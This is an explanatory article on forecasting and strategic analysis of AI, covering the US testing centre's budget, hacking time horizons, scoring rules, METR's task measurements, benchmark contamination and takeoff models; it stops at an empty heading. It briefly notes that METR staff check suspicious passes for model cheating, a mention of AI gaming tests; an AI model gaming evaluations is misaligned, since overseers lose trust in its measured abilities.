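# Forecasting and Strategic Analysis of AI as Research Work

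## The work and the questions it answers

Forecasting and strategic analysis of AI is research on where artificial intelligence is heading and what governments, companies and funders should do about it. The people who do this work measure trends in AI systems, put probabilities and dates on future events, estimate the cost of policy options, and write up the results for anyone who acts on them. Most of them work outside universities, in think tanks, small research nonprofits, government institutes and AI companies. Their main difficulty is that AI systems change a good deal in the time it takes to settle a budget or a law, which can be a year or more.

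### One funding decision

On 25 June 2026 the science committee of the US House of Representatives had to decide how much AI testing the government should pay for. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small Commerce Department office, checks new AI models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. Congress had given it up to $10 million for the year, and a bill before the committee would raise the permitted sum to $20 million. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, thought that was too little. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), he offered an amendment for $100 million and then withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet know exactly how much the office needed.

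An analyst can't directly answer "how much testing is enough?" because no event would show the answer to be right or wrong. Analysts usually split it into narrower questions, such as whether AI systems are improving at harmful things fast enough to justify more testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's larger British counterpart, has measured the rate of improvement in hacking. Its staff gave AI models a set of self-contained hacking tasks, estimated how long each would take a human expert, and worked out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time (its "time horizon"). AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this length was doubling every 4.7 months as of February 2026, down from AISI's estimate of eight months the previous November. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did better than both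 trends predicted. Models are clearly improving at these tasks, but the exact rate is less certain because only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models solve nearly all of them. The results also don't show how a model would perform against a defended network.

Forecasting actual harm requires a different question. In December 2025 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a crowd-forecasting platform, opened one whose outcome anyone could later check, *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025). It covered attacks on critical national infrastructure in any G20 country, with a deadline of 1 July 2026. Sixty-seven people made 327 forecasts. Early in 2026 the initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page showed a consensus of 15%, and one participant had forecast as low as 2%.

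A forecast of 15% is high enough to worry an official setting a budget, but it doesn't show whether spending another $10 million on testing would lower that figure. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field from the research organisation RAND, gives this as one reason why decision-makers have underused forecasts. Someone therefore has to work out what the official's options are.

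The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated the centre's budget by listing the jobs assigned to it in the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, estimating the staff each job needs, and assuming a total cost of about $350,000 a year per employee. It compared the results with staffing at similar bodies, including AISI. The four main blocks of work come to $52 million, and support staff, overheads, contracts and computing bring the total to $84 million. The method is explained clearly enough for readers to challenge its assumptions. For instance, it sets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or less than $6 million a year, which seems low for an office that has to run the most advanced models repeatedly. A rival estimate, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, gives a wide range and includes a large setup cost.

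| Annual budget | Origin of the figure | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| $10M | 2026 appropriation | Testing at about the present scale |
| $20M | House bill | Much the same work, done somewhat better |
| $26M | Institute for Progress, "limited" centre | Basic tests and standards, little work with industry or abroad |
| $84M | Institute for Progress, "equipped" centre | Every task in the AI Action Plan |
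| $67–155M | Federation of American Scientists | An enlarged centre with high-security computing, after $155–275M to set up |

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that a House procedural rule blocked the larger sum. A bill can't authorise more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which for this centre was $20 million. Obernolte may well have been unsure about the right figure, but settling it would not have got the amendment through. The choice that June between $84 million and $100 million made no difference, because both exceeded the ceiling.

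The brief that reaches the official is perhaps two pages long, so it omits most of this. It keeps the decision and its date, a recommendation, a few options with their costs, a couple of lines on the threat and how far to trust the numbers, and a note of what would change the advice. One defensible recommendation would be to take the $20 million now, since the rules allow no more, and then press for the $27 million in the president's 2027 budget request through the separate bill that provides the money. The second step had some chance of success, since the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told Obernolte in January that the centre could benefit from more resources, as FedScoop (2026) reported.

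A good brief might also have put less weight on money. By November the centre had a new name (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence), no permanent leader and the same $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). It had also stopped publishing its research. Transformer counts a temporary loan to the US centre, so it puts the British budget at almost six times the American one. On either figure, extra money for tests is worth less than the table suggests when the results stay unpublished.

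### Forecasting, strategic analysis and macrostrategy

Forecasting means stating a probability, date or range for something that people can later check, such as a 15% chance of an attack before a deadline. Strategic analysis is research on which actors, constraints and options matter as AI develops, and on what a given actor should do. Finding out that a House rule caps the sum, and what each budget would buy, is strategic analysis. Macrostrategy is strategic research on the largest and least settled questions, usually several steps from any current policy. A macrostrategist looking at the testing centre might ask whether checking models one at a time would still help once AI systems do most AI research and new models arrive faster than anyone can check them.

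Other macrostrategy topics are even further from immediate policy decisions. *Macrostrategy research*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, includes how to govern resources if civilisation expands into space and what a good long-run future would look like. 80,000 Hours guesses that only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy work on AI. It credits earlier work of this kind with raising the idea that AI systems might deserve moral consideration, which Anthropic now takes up as "AI welfare". It also concedes that researchers often can't check their conclusions against anything.

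These activities overlap. An older career guide by AI Safety Fundamentals, a training programme, treats forecasting as part of strategy, listing technical forecasting among eight approaches that also include monitoring chip supply chains, studying historical cases and macrostrategy. The guide also describes a chain in which strategists choose high-level goals, policy developers turn them into proposals, advocates persuade decision-makers and others carry out the policy, though information often flows back up the chain. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* places forecasting under policy research, while its *Forecasting research and implementation* treats forecasting as a separate profession whose members develop and test methods of judgement and try to get institutions to adopt them. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, is both macrostrategy and forecasting.

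In practice, a rough test is enough to tell forecasting questions from strategic ones. A question is a forecasting question if a neutral referee could settle it once a deadline has passed, and a strategic one if the right answer depends on who is asking and what they can do.

### What analysts get asked

Some questions are about inputs, such as how fast compute (the computing resources used to train and run AI systems) is growing and who pays for it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such trends, calculated in 2024 that the compute behind leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year, one of the figures that Sarma and colleagues cite. Future inputs are harder to estimate. For *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about company valuations and the building of very large data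 centres. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood argue that a small team of informed analysts could have predicted AI's soaring demand for energy years ahead. Such claims are easy to make in hindsight, which is one reason forecasters like to record their numbers beforehand.

That same group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, is a regular source on adoption and economic effects. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the panel every month. According to Sarma and colleagues' summary, its median expert expects AI to rank by 2040 as something like a "technology of the century", but the experts disagree a lot. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half the variation in all the panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from differences between experts.

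Researchers can measure where companies and countries stand relative to one another, but the results go out of date quickly. AISI compared the best closed models with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on short hacking tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks, a lag of four to seven months. Open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 had trailed by six to ten months. When a testing centre finds a danger in a closed model, which its maker can still restrict, this lag is roughly the time left before the same danger appears in an open-weight model that nobody can recall.

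Risk forecasts often start from a base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. One of the July 2026 reports on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, by Matthew van der Merwe, examines whether AI could enable a catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid. Such an attack would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week, roughly ten thousand times the disruption caused by any grid cyberattack on record. No attack on that scale has happened, so the base rate is zero. A forecaster would therefore begin with a very low number and have to justify each increase, for instance by showing which part of such an attack AI makes easier. The choice of comparison matters a lot, because the base rate would be higher if the forecaster counted grid cyberattacks of any size.

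Analysts estimate the likely effects of a policy with conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if a named event or policy occurs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again assuming that large language models had reached various levels of ability, and again assuming that various safeguards were in place. The experts thought that the risk would increase substantially if models passed certain performance tests. The difference between the forecasts with and without a safeguard is an estimate of how much that safeguard would reduce the risk.

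This estimate may not show the policy's effect, though. Suppose forecasters give a higher chance of a major cyberattack in worlds where Congress triples the testing budget. Congress is more likely to spend the money after a scare, so forecasters may see a bigger budget as a sign of a more dangerous world, even if they don't think testing causes attacks. Question writers can reduce this problem by telling forecasters to hold everything else fixed, but only one of the two worlds happens, so the forecast for the other can't be scored. Forecasting whether a policy will happen is more straightforward. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists estimated when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model.

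### From "when will AGI arrive?" to a question with an answer

Dates for capabilities get most of the public attention, and "when will AGI arrive?" gets most of that. Nobody can forecast it as asked. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most economically valuable work, but forecasters use the term for a whole family of targets. Sarma and colleagues collect eight. These six show the spread:

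| Target | What has to be true | Trouble for a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Economic task completion | AI does most economically valuable work at or above human level | Which tasks count, and how many are "most"? |
| High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) | AI carries out most professions at least as well as a typical human | Surveys word it in different ways |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI matches or beats the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | Someone has to find and test the best |
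| Cognitive equivalence | AI matches a well-educated adult across ten areas of ability (GPT-4 scored 27%, GPT-5 57%) | A high score need not mean useful work |
| Automated AI research | AI does all or nearly all of the work of improving AI | Mostly visible only inside companies |
| Transformative AI | AI changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did | Clear only in hindsight |

Careful people slip between these. Sarma and colleagues themselves describe HLMI in one place as machines outperforming humans at every task, and in another as machines matching a typical human in most professions. Those are very different bars. (Language models drafted most of their report, and the researchers checked and revised it.)

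A forecaster can make a vague question answerable by first considering what the person asking would do with the answer. An official who wants to know when to expand a testing centre probably cares about AI that can do long stretches of technical work alone. Sarma and colleagues propose a similar trigger, AI systems completing multiweek software projects autonomously. That is more specific, but people could still disagree about what counts as "completing" and "autonomously". So the forecaster writes resolution criteria, the rules that settle whether the event has happened. The question might become whether METR, a nonprofit that measures AI on software tasks, will publish before 1 January 2029 an estimate that some AI system completes tasks of 160 skilled human working hours at a 50% success rate. Because this version has a threshold, a deadline and a source to settle the question, people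 who disagree completely about the nature of intelligence can still estimate its probability.

The new question covers software but leaves out nursing, plumbing and management. Sarma and colleagues suspect that this kind of narrowing biases the dates on forecasting platforms, since a target precise enough to settle tends to be easier to reach than the broad idea behind it. On one such platform, Metaculus, the median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, under criteria that set a lower bar than many definitions do. The source used to settle a question can also fall short. AISI's longest hacking task takes an expert 12 hours, so a question that required AISI to report a 24-hour horizon could resolve "no" just because the test had run out of hard tasks, however good the models had become. A careful question writer states in advance what happens in that case.

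A forecaster also has to specify which stage a date refers to. Capability comes first, when at least one system can do the task, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment means the capability is in products and workflows that many people use. Social effect begins when the change shows up at scale in productivity, jobs or national security. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

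How long the gaps last is an open question. When American factories electrified, productivity gains lagged behind adoption by two to four decades. But software spreads much faster than wiring, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Very capable AI might also help with its own rollout. Surveys may not show how long the gaps will last. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues explain in one place that the later target also requires economic deployment, but elsewhere they use the same 69-year difference to show how much the wording of a question affects the answers. If wording accounts for a good part of the difference, it is no guide to how long deployment takes.

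The stage that matters depends on the decision. Dangerous abilities can do harm before most people have access to them, so the budget for a testing centre should track what AI systems can do. A retraining programme for workers can wait for evidence from the labour market, which comes later but is better.

### Keeping score

Once questions resolve, forecasters can check their calibration, which is how closely the probabilities they stated match how often the events happened. For example, about 80% of the events a forecaster gives an 80% chance should happen. According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus crowd has a strong calibration record on resolved questions. No one has such a record for AGI because none of those forecasts has come due, and skill on short-term questions may not carry over.

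The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time. On the cyberattack question, the crowd's 15% would score about 0.02 if no qualifying attack occurred and 0.72 if one did. The lone forecaster's 2% would score close to zero if no attack occurred, about 0.02 better than the crowd, and 0.96 if one did, about 0.24 worse.

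Squaring the error removes any reason for forecasters to state a probability other than the one they believe. If the true chance of an event is *p* and a forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*.

The Brier score also measures how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration does not. Suppose 20 of 100 questions turn out "yes". A forecaster who answers 20% to all of them is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.16. A colleague gives 80% to 20 questions, of which 16 happen, and 5% to the other 80, of which 4 happen. That colleague is also perfectly calibrated but gets a better score of 0.07. Both measures need a lot of resolved questions. One result, such as whether the attack came by July, is very little evidence of who forecast well.

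### Who employs the people who do this

| Kind of employer | Example | One product |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement group | Epoch AI | Estimates of how fast training compute grows |
| Forecasting institute | Forecasting Research Institute | The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel |
| Think tank | Institute for Progress | The $26M and $84M budgets for the US testing centre |
| Government body | AISI | Time horizons for hacking tasks |
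| AI company | OpenAI | The Preparedness Framework, which ties stronger safety measures to specific dangerous capabilities |
| Funder | Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Biological Anchors" model of when AGI might arrive |

Macrostrategy has few homes of its own. 80,000 Hours names Forethought, a small research group, as the clearest example.

The categories overlap, and so do the interests behind them. The Institute for Progress estimated the cost of the testing centre, then urged Congress in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* to provide at least that much. This isn't underhand, but readers should know that the estimate came from an organisation campaigning for the funding. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of both 80,000 Hours and Transformer, and both disclose this. AI companies know the most about their own systems and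 have the most to gain or lose from what people expect of those systems. This is partly why Sarma and colleagues want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

Some of these employers have closed, including the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which left a read-only archive. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute, two centres of the older macrostrategy work, have also shut down. Closures are a practical problem for long-range forecasting because someone has to score a forecast for 2040 when that year arrives.

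## Measuring trends and building models of AI progress

Most forecasts of AI progress start with a trend. The analyst picks a quantity, collects its past values, fits a line to them and extends the line. A causal model also describes what drives the growth, so the analyst can work out what would happen if a driver changed. Either way, the quantity has to mean the same thing throughout the period. This is hard to achieve for AI because tests stop being useful measures as the systems improve.

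### Counting compute

Training compute is one of the better quantities to start with. It is a count of the arithmetic operations that go into training a model, so it has no maximum, and an operation in 2010 is the same unit as an operation in 2026. AI companies often keep the figure secret, which leaves Epoch AI to estimate it. If a company has published the size of a model and of its training data, the usual formula is

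compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so training it took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. If a company has published neither its model's parameter count nor its token count, an analyst can estimate the operations by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the fraction of top speed the chips actually reached, which the analyst often has to guess.

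The analyst then decides which models to plot. Companies release far more small models than large ones, so a line fitted to all of them would sit well below the leading models. Steady growth follows *C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × *g*ᵗ, where *g* is the yearly growth factor. Taking logarithms gives a straight line, log *C*₀ + *t* log *g*. Its slope gives the growth rate, and the scatter of points around it gives a first idea of the uncertainty. For leading models since 2010, Sarma and colleagues report growth of four to six times a year, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6 months.

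The difference between fourfold and sixfold annual growth compounds. Over five years, fourfold growth multiplies compute by about 1,000, while sixfold growth multiplies it by about 7,800. Extending the trend also assumes that funding keeps growing. Sarma and colleagues put the cost of the largest training runs in early 2026 at $100 million to $1 billion. If compute quadruples every year while chips deliver 40% more operations per dollar each year, a $1 billion run would become a $190 billion run in five years, which even the largest technology companies might find hard to justify.

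An analyst can check whether a trend has changed by fitting one straight line to the data, then two lines that meet at some date, and seeing whether the two lines fit enough better to justify the extra parameters. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* looked for a change of pace in four measures of what models can do. It found a clear acceleration in several of them around 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived. Few tests cover enough generations of models for this kind of analysis, and those that do tend to focus on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both subjects, which makes it easy to train models on them by rewarding correct answers. Epoch AI therefore warns that other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

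### From human hours to a time horizon

Forecasters mostly want to know what AI systems can do with compute. METR's time horizon has become the best-known measure of this. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it and set the success rate at 50%, whereas AISI's hacking figures use 80%.

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of its tasks. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so that one very slow worker doesn't distort the figure. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. The models then attempt the same tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes about 230 tasks in some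 80 families, with each model typically making eight attempts per task. METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail, and staff check suspicious passes for cheating.

METR then fits a curve to each model's results. If *t* is the human length of a task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

When *t* equals *h*, this comes to one half. β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β of about 0.86. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would then complete 8-hour tasks 80% of the time and 200-hour tasks 20% of the time.

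The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often mistake it for the time that an AI system can work on its own. Models usually finish several times faster than a human would. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of solving a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which was GPT-5's horizon, the model always solved roughly a third, always failed another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who already knew the code would be quicker.

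The last step is to plot each model's horizon on a log scale against its release date and fit a line, as for compute. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

### An extrapolation and how it turned out

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. If horizons double every *d* months, then after *t* months the best model should have a horizon of

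*h*(*t*) = 5 × 2^(*t*/*d*) hours

A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, which is 32 times as long as five hours and therefore five doublings away.

| Doubling time | Horizon after a year | Time to reach 160 hours | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 16 hours | 35 months | October 2028 |
| 4 months | 40 hours | 20 months | July 2027 |
| 3.6 months | 50 hours | 18 months | May 2027 |

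At the start of 2026, an analyst could have defended a doubling time of either four or seven months for AI time horizons. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an update with more long tasks, gave a long-run doubling time of 196 days, a little over six months, but recent models were improving faster. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. The post argued that companies had been rapidly increasing the share of compute they used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that this source of growth would diminish once the share was large. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, expected growth between the slower and faster trends. Her median forecast for the time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40, as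 she recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

METR published its next big update on 20 November 2026, just under a year after the release of Opus 4.5. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is 40 hours, so the trend line with a four-month doubling time was almost exactly right, and the seven-month line was too low by a factor of 2.5. The match is partly luck, since METR had changed its tasks in between and the five-hour starting point was uncertain, but the slowdown had not happened.

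The sample question in the previous section was whether METR would report a 160-hour horizon before 1 January 2029. Even the slow trend line reaches 160 hours two months before that date. The greater risk to a "yes" is that METR won't have the tasks to measure a horizon that long.

### Running out of tasks

METR was short of hard tasks for most of 2026. Its original set consisted mostly of tasks that took people eight hours or less. Version 1.1 added longer ones, but METR had measured how long people took on only five of its 31 long tasks and had to estimate the rest. By METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the best models were already close to solving the whole set. In May METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

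The problem is easiest to see with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR needs both tasks that a model can solve and tasks that it can't to bracket its ability. If the model solves nearly everything, the data give a lower bound on its horizon but no real upper bound, and a few lucky or unlucky runs on the longest tasks can change the estimate a lot.

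The November update adds tasks that would take people far longer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) still say that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Most of METR's time horizon trend would probably survive better measurement, though individual horizons are less certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%. These results are consistent, because an error that multiplies every task length by the same factor shifts all the horizons without changing the doubling time. An error that grows with task length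 would change the doubling time. That could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest workers, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check.

Equal steps on the chart also aren't equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps. This makes some earlier progress look less impressive, but it does little to discount the past year's progress, because the leading models were by then well above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises close to steadily.

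The more serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. METR's tasks are self-contained, and most have a clear definition of success. METR found that models did much worse when people judged the quality of the whole result than when a program checked it. The November update includes some tasks that call for judgement. For these tasks, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

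Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimated METR time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizon was 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal one and 41 times longer than Google's. If the 33-fold gap stayed constant, real work would trail the METR trend by only about 18 months at the current pace, because 33-fold is about five doublings. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the METR trend is the wrong one to extend when forecasting progress on ordinary research work. The evidence for this slower growth is only four months of data from one company, but this is the comparison that most needs repeating.

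### Why benchmarks mislead

METR's shortage of tasks is an extreme case of saturation, which happens when scores get so close to the maximum that a test no longer separates good systems from better ones. When MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 subjects, came out in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and leading models since then have scored in the high 80s. Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test from early 2025, is also moving toward saturation. The first models scored about 8%, and by November 2026 Anthropic was reporting 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Because scores on these tests can't exceed 100%, a flattening trend may reflect the limits of the test rather than a slowdown in the models' progress.

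Scores can also rise because the questions have leaked into the training data. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed a wrong answer option from MMLU questions and asked GPT-4 to supply it. GPT-4 gave the missing option 57% of the time, which is hard to do without having seen the questions, since a wrong option could be almost anything.

Even a clean benchmark score may not measure what people think it does. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles designed to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, where memorised answers wouldn't help. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was scoring about 85% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 70%. The scores alone don't show whether the models had become much better at abstract reasoning or their developers had become better at preparing them for this style of puzzle.

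Who funds a benchmark also matters. Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI, which had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about this arrangement, which became public on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders had assumed the test was independent and had no way to rule out an advantage. Epoch AI also supplies much of the field's trend data, which makes the episode awkward for anyone hoping to rely on a few trusted measurers.

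Developers can also skew comparisons in simpler ways. Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LM Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences, but released a substantially different version. Sarma and colleagues also note that developers often test their own models with unusual prompts, and that outside testers often get much lower scores. It is better not to mix developers' scores with independent ones in a trend line, because a change of tester can look like a change in ability.

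### Biological anchors

Trend lines can't give a date for AGI unless someone specifies what level of the trend counts. In 2020 Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to do this for compute by using the human brain as a reference point. Her "biological anchors" model first estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system with the methods of 2020. It then projects how much compute the largest project could afford in each later year, given falling hardware prices, growing budgets and more efficient algorithms. The chance of transformative AI being affordable by a given year is

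P(compute required ≤ compute available that year)

The compute requirement is the difficult part to estimate. One anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a plausible but very uncertain figure, a billion seconds (about 32 years) comes to 10²⁴ operations. Another is all the computation our ancestors' nervous systems performed over evolution, around 10⁴¹ operations. Others are based on the size of a brain-like neural network and how much data it would need. Cotra weighted the anchors and combined them into one distribution. The median date was around 2050.

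The forecast date depends largely on the weights given to those anchors. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, each extra factor of ten in the requirement delays the date by about 18 months. The 17 factors of ten between 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ therefore add 26 years, even if such growth could continue for that long. According to Sarma and colleagues, critics pointed out that the calculation may not change the views of people who start out disagreeing about the brain. There is also no proof that brain-sized compute is enough to produce human-level ability.

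The model made people state their assumptions, so those assumptions could be updated. Algorithms improved and training budgets grew, both faster than Cotra had assumed. Later analyses that put newer trends into similar models gave central estimates around 2030.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Biological anchors forecasts a date but covers little of what happens around it. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, extended the approach in 2023 to model takeoff, the period when AI does much of the work of improving AI. His inputs include the training compute needed for full automation, the growth of spending and hardware, and how readily AI can replace human researchers. In his model, more compute and better software let AI take over more research tasks, which speeds up further hardware and software progress. The model produces a range of possible takeoff speeds.

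A simplified model shows why the result can vary so much. Suppose AI already does all software research, and the amount of research done each month is proportional to the quality of the software. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of the total research ever done. Each doubling of software quality then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 29% less time than the last, so progress keeps accelerating. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is one half, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress keeps slowing.

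Davidson's actual model is more complicated, because researchers also need compute for experiments, and AI that writes code instantly may still have to wait for results. Davidson found that under a wide range of assumptions, the move from AI that slightly speeds up research to AI that can replace human researchers could take a few years rather than the decades many people had expected. Sarma and colleagues say this result depends mostly on the assumed rate and ceiling of research automation. They add that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested Davidson's model or Cotra's.

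### The AI Futures Project's model

The timelines model that the AI Futures Project published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 extrapolated the time horizon trend in METR's chart until AI reached the level of a superhuman coder. In some simulations, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before.

Under that assumption, if the first doubling takes four months, all the later ones together take 4 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at five hours or five seconds. The pseudonymous physicist titotal made this a main point of *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* in June 2025. Titotal argued that the accelerating curve had little empirical or theoretical support, that the measured starting horizon hardly affected the answer, and that the code didn't always match the written description.

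Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, published a reply conceding some of the errors, and he revised the model. He defended the curve, arguing that an AI system that can do any task a human can, however long, effectively has an infinite horizon, which ordinary exponential growth never reaches. He also thought that moving from one-year to two-year tasks probably takes fewer new skills than moving from one-week to two-week tasks.

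Lifland's argument is a good reason to expect the line to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show when. METR had looked for such a bend using models released up to March 2025 and found that a plain exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. On the data available at the time, titotal had the better argument about how much confidence to place in the curve.

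In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with a more detailed one. Its central quantity is effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The simulation runs roughly as follows:

1. Set the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
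2. Project the growth of chips, staff and algorithms, with AI taking over more of the coding as effective compute rises.
3. Do the same for "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run.
4. Feed the faster research back into better algorithms, and repeat.

The modellers run this many times with different parameters to get a spread of dates for each milestone. At first they set the requirement in step 1 from METR's horizons, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows the effect of that choice. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, cut his estimates of the current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4, and of the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. His median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

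By a rough calculation, Kokotajlo's changes to those two inputs move the date two years earlier. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon at 50% implies about 2.4 hours at 80%. If the horizon grows exponentially from there, his old inputs give a date in spring 2031 and his new ones give spring 2029. Reaching mid-2028 also requires growth faster than exponential. One of the inputs, the required horizon, is a judgement, which he changed because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

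Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that it's unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. In August they added two other ways to set the requirement, using AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' engineers. They prefer uplift, and extrapolate the amount by which it exceeds 1. For example, if engineers were working 1.5 times as fast and the excess of 0.5 doubled every six months, they would be working five times as fast after 18 months. Uplift is closer than a test score to what they are forecasting, but the method depends on knowing the uplift.

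### A surprise in November

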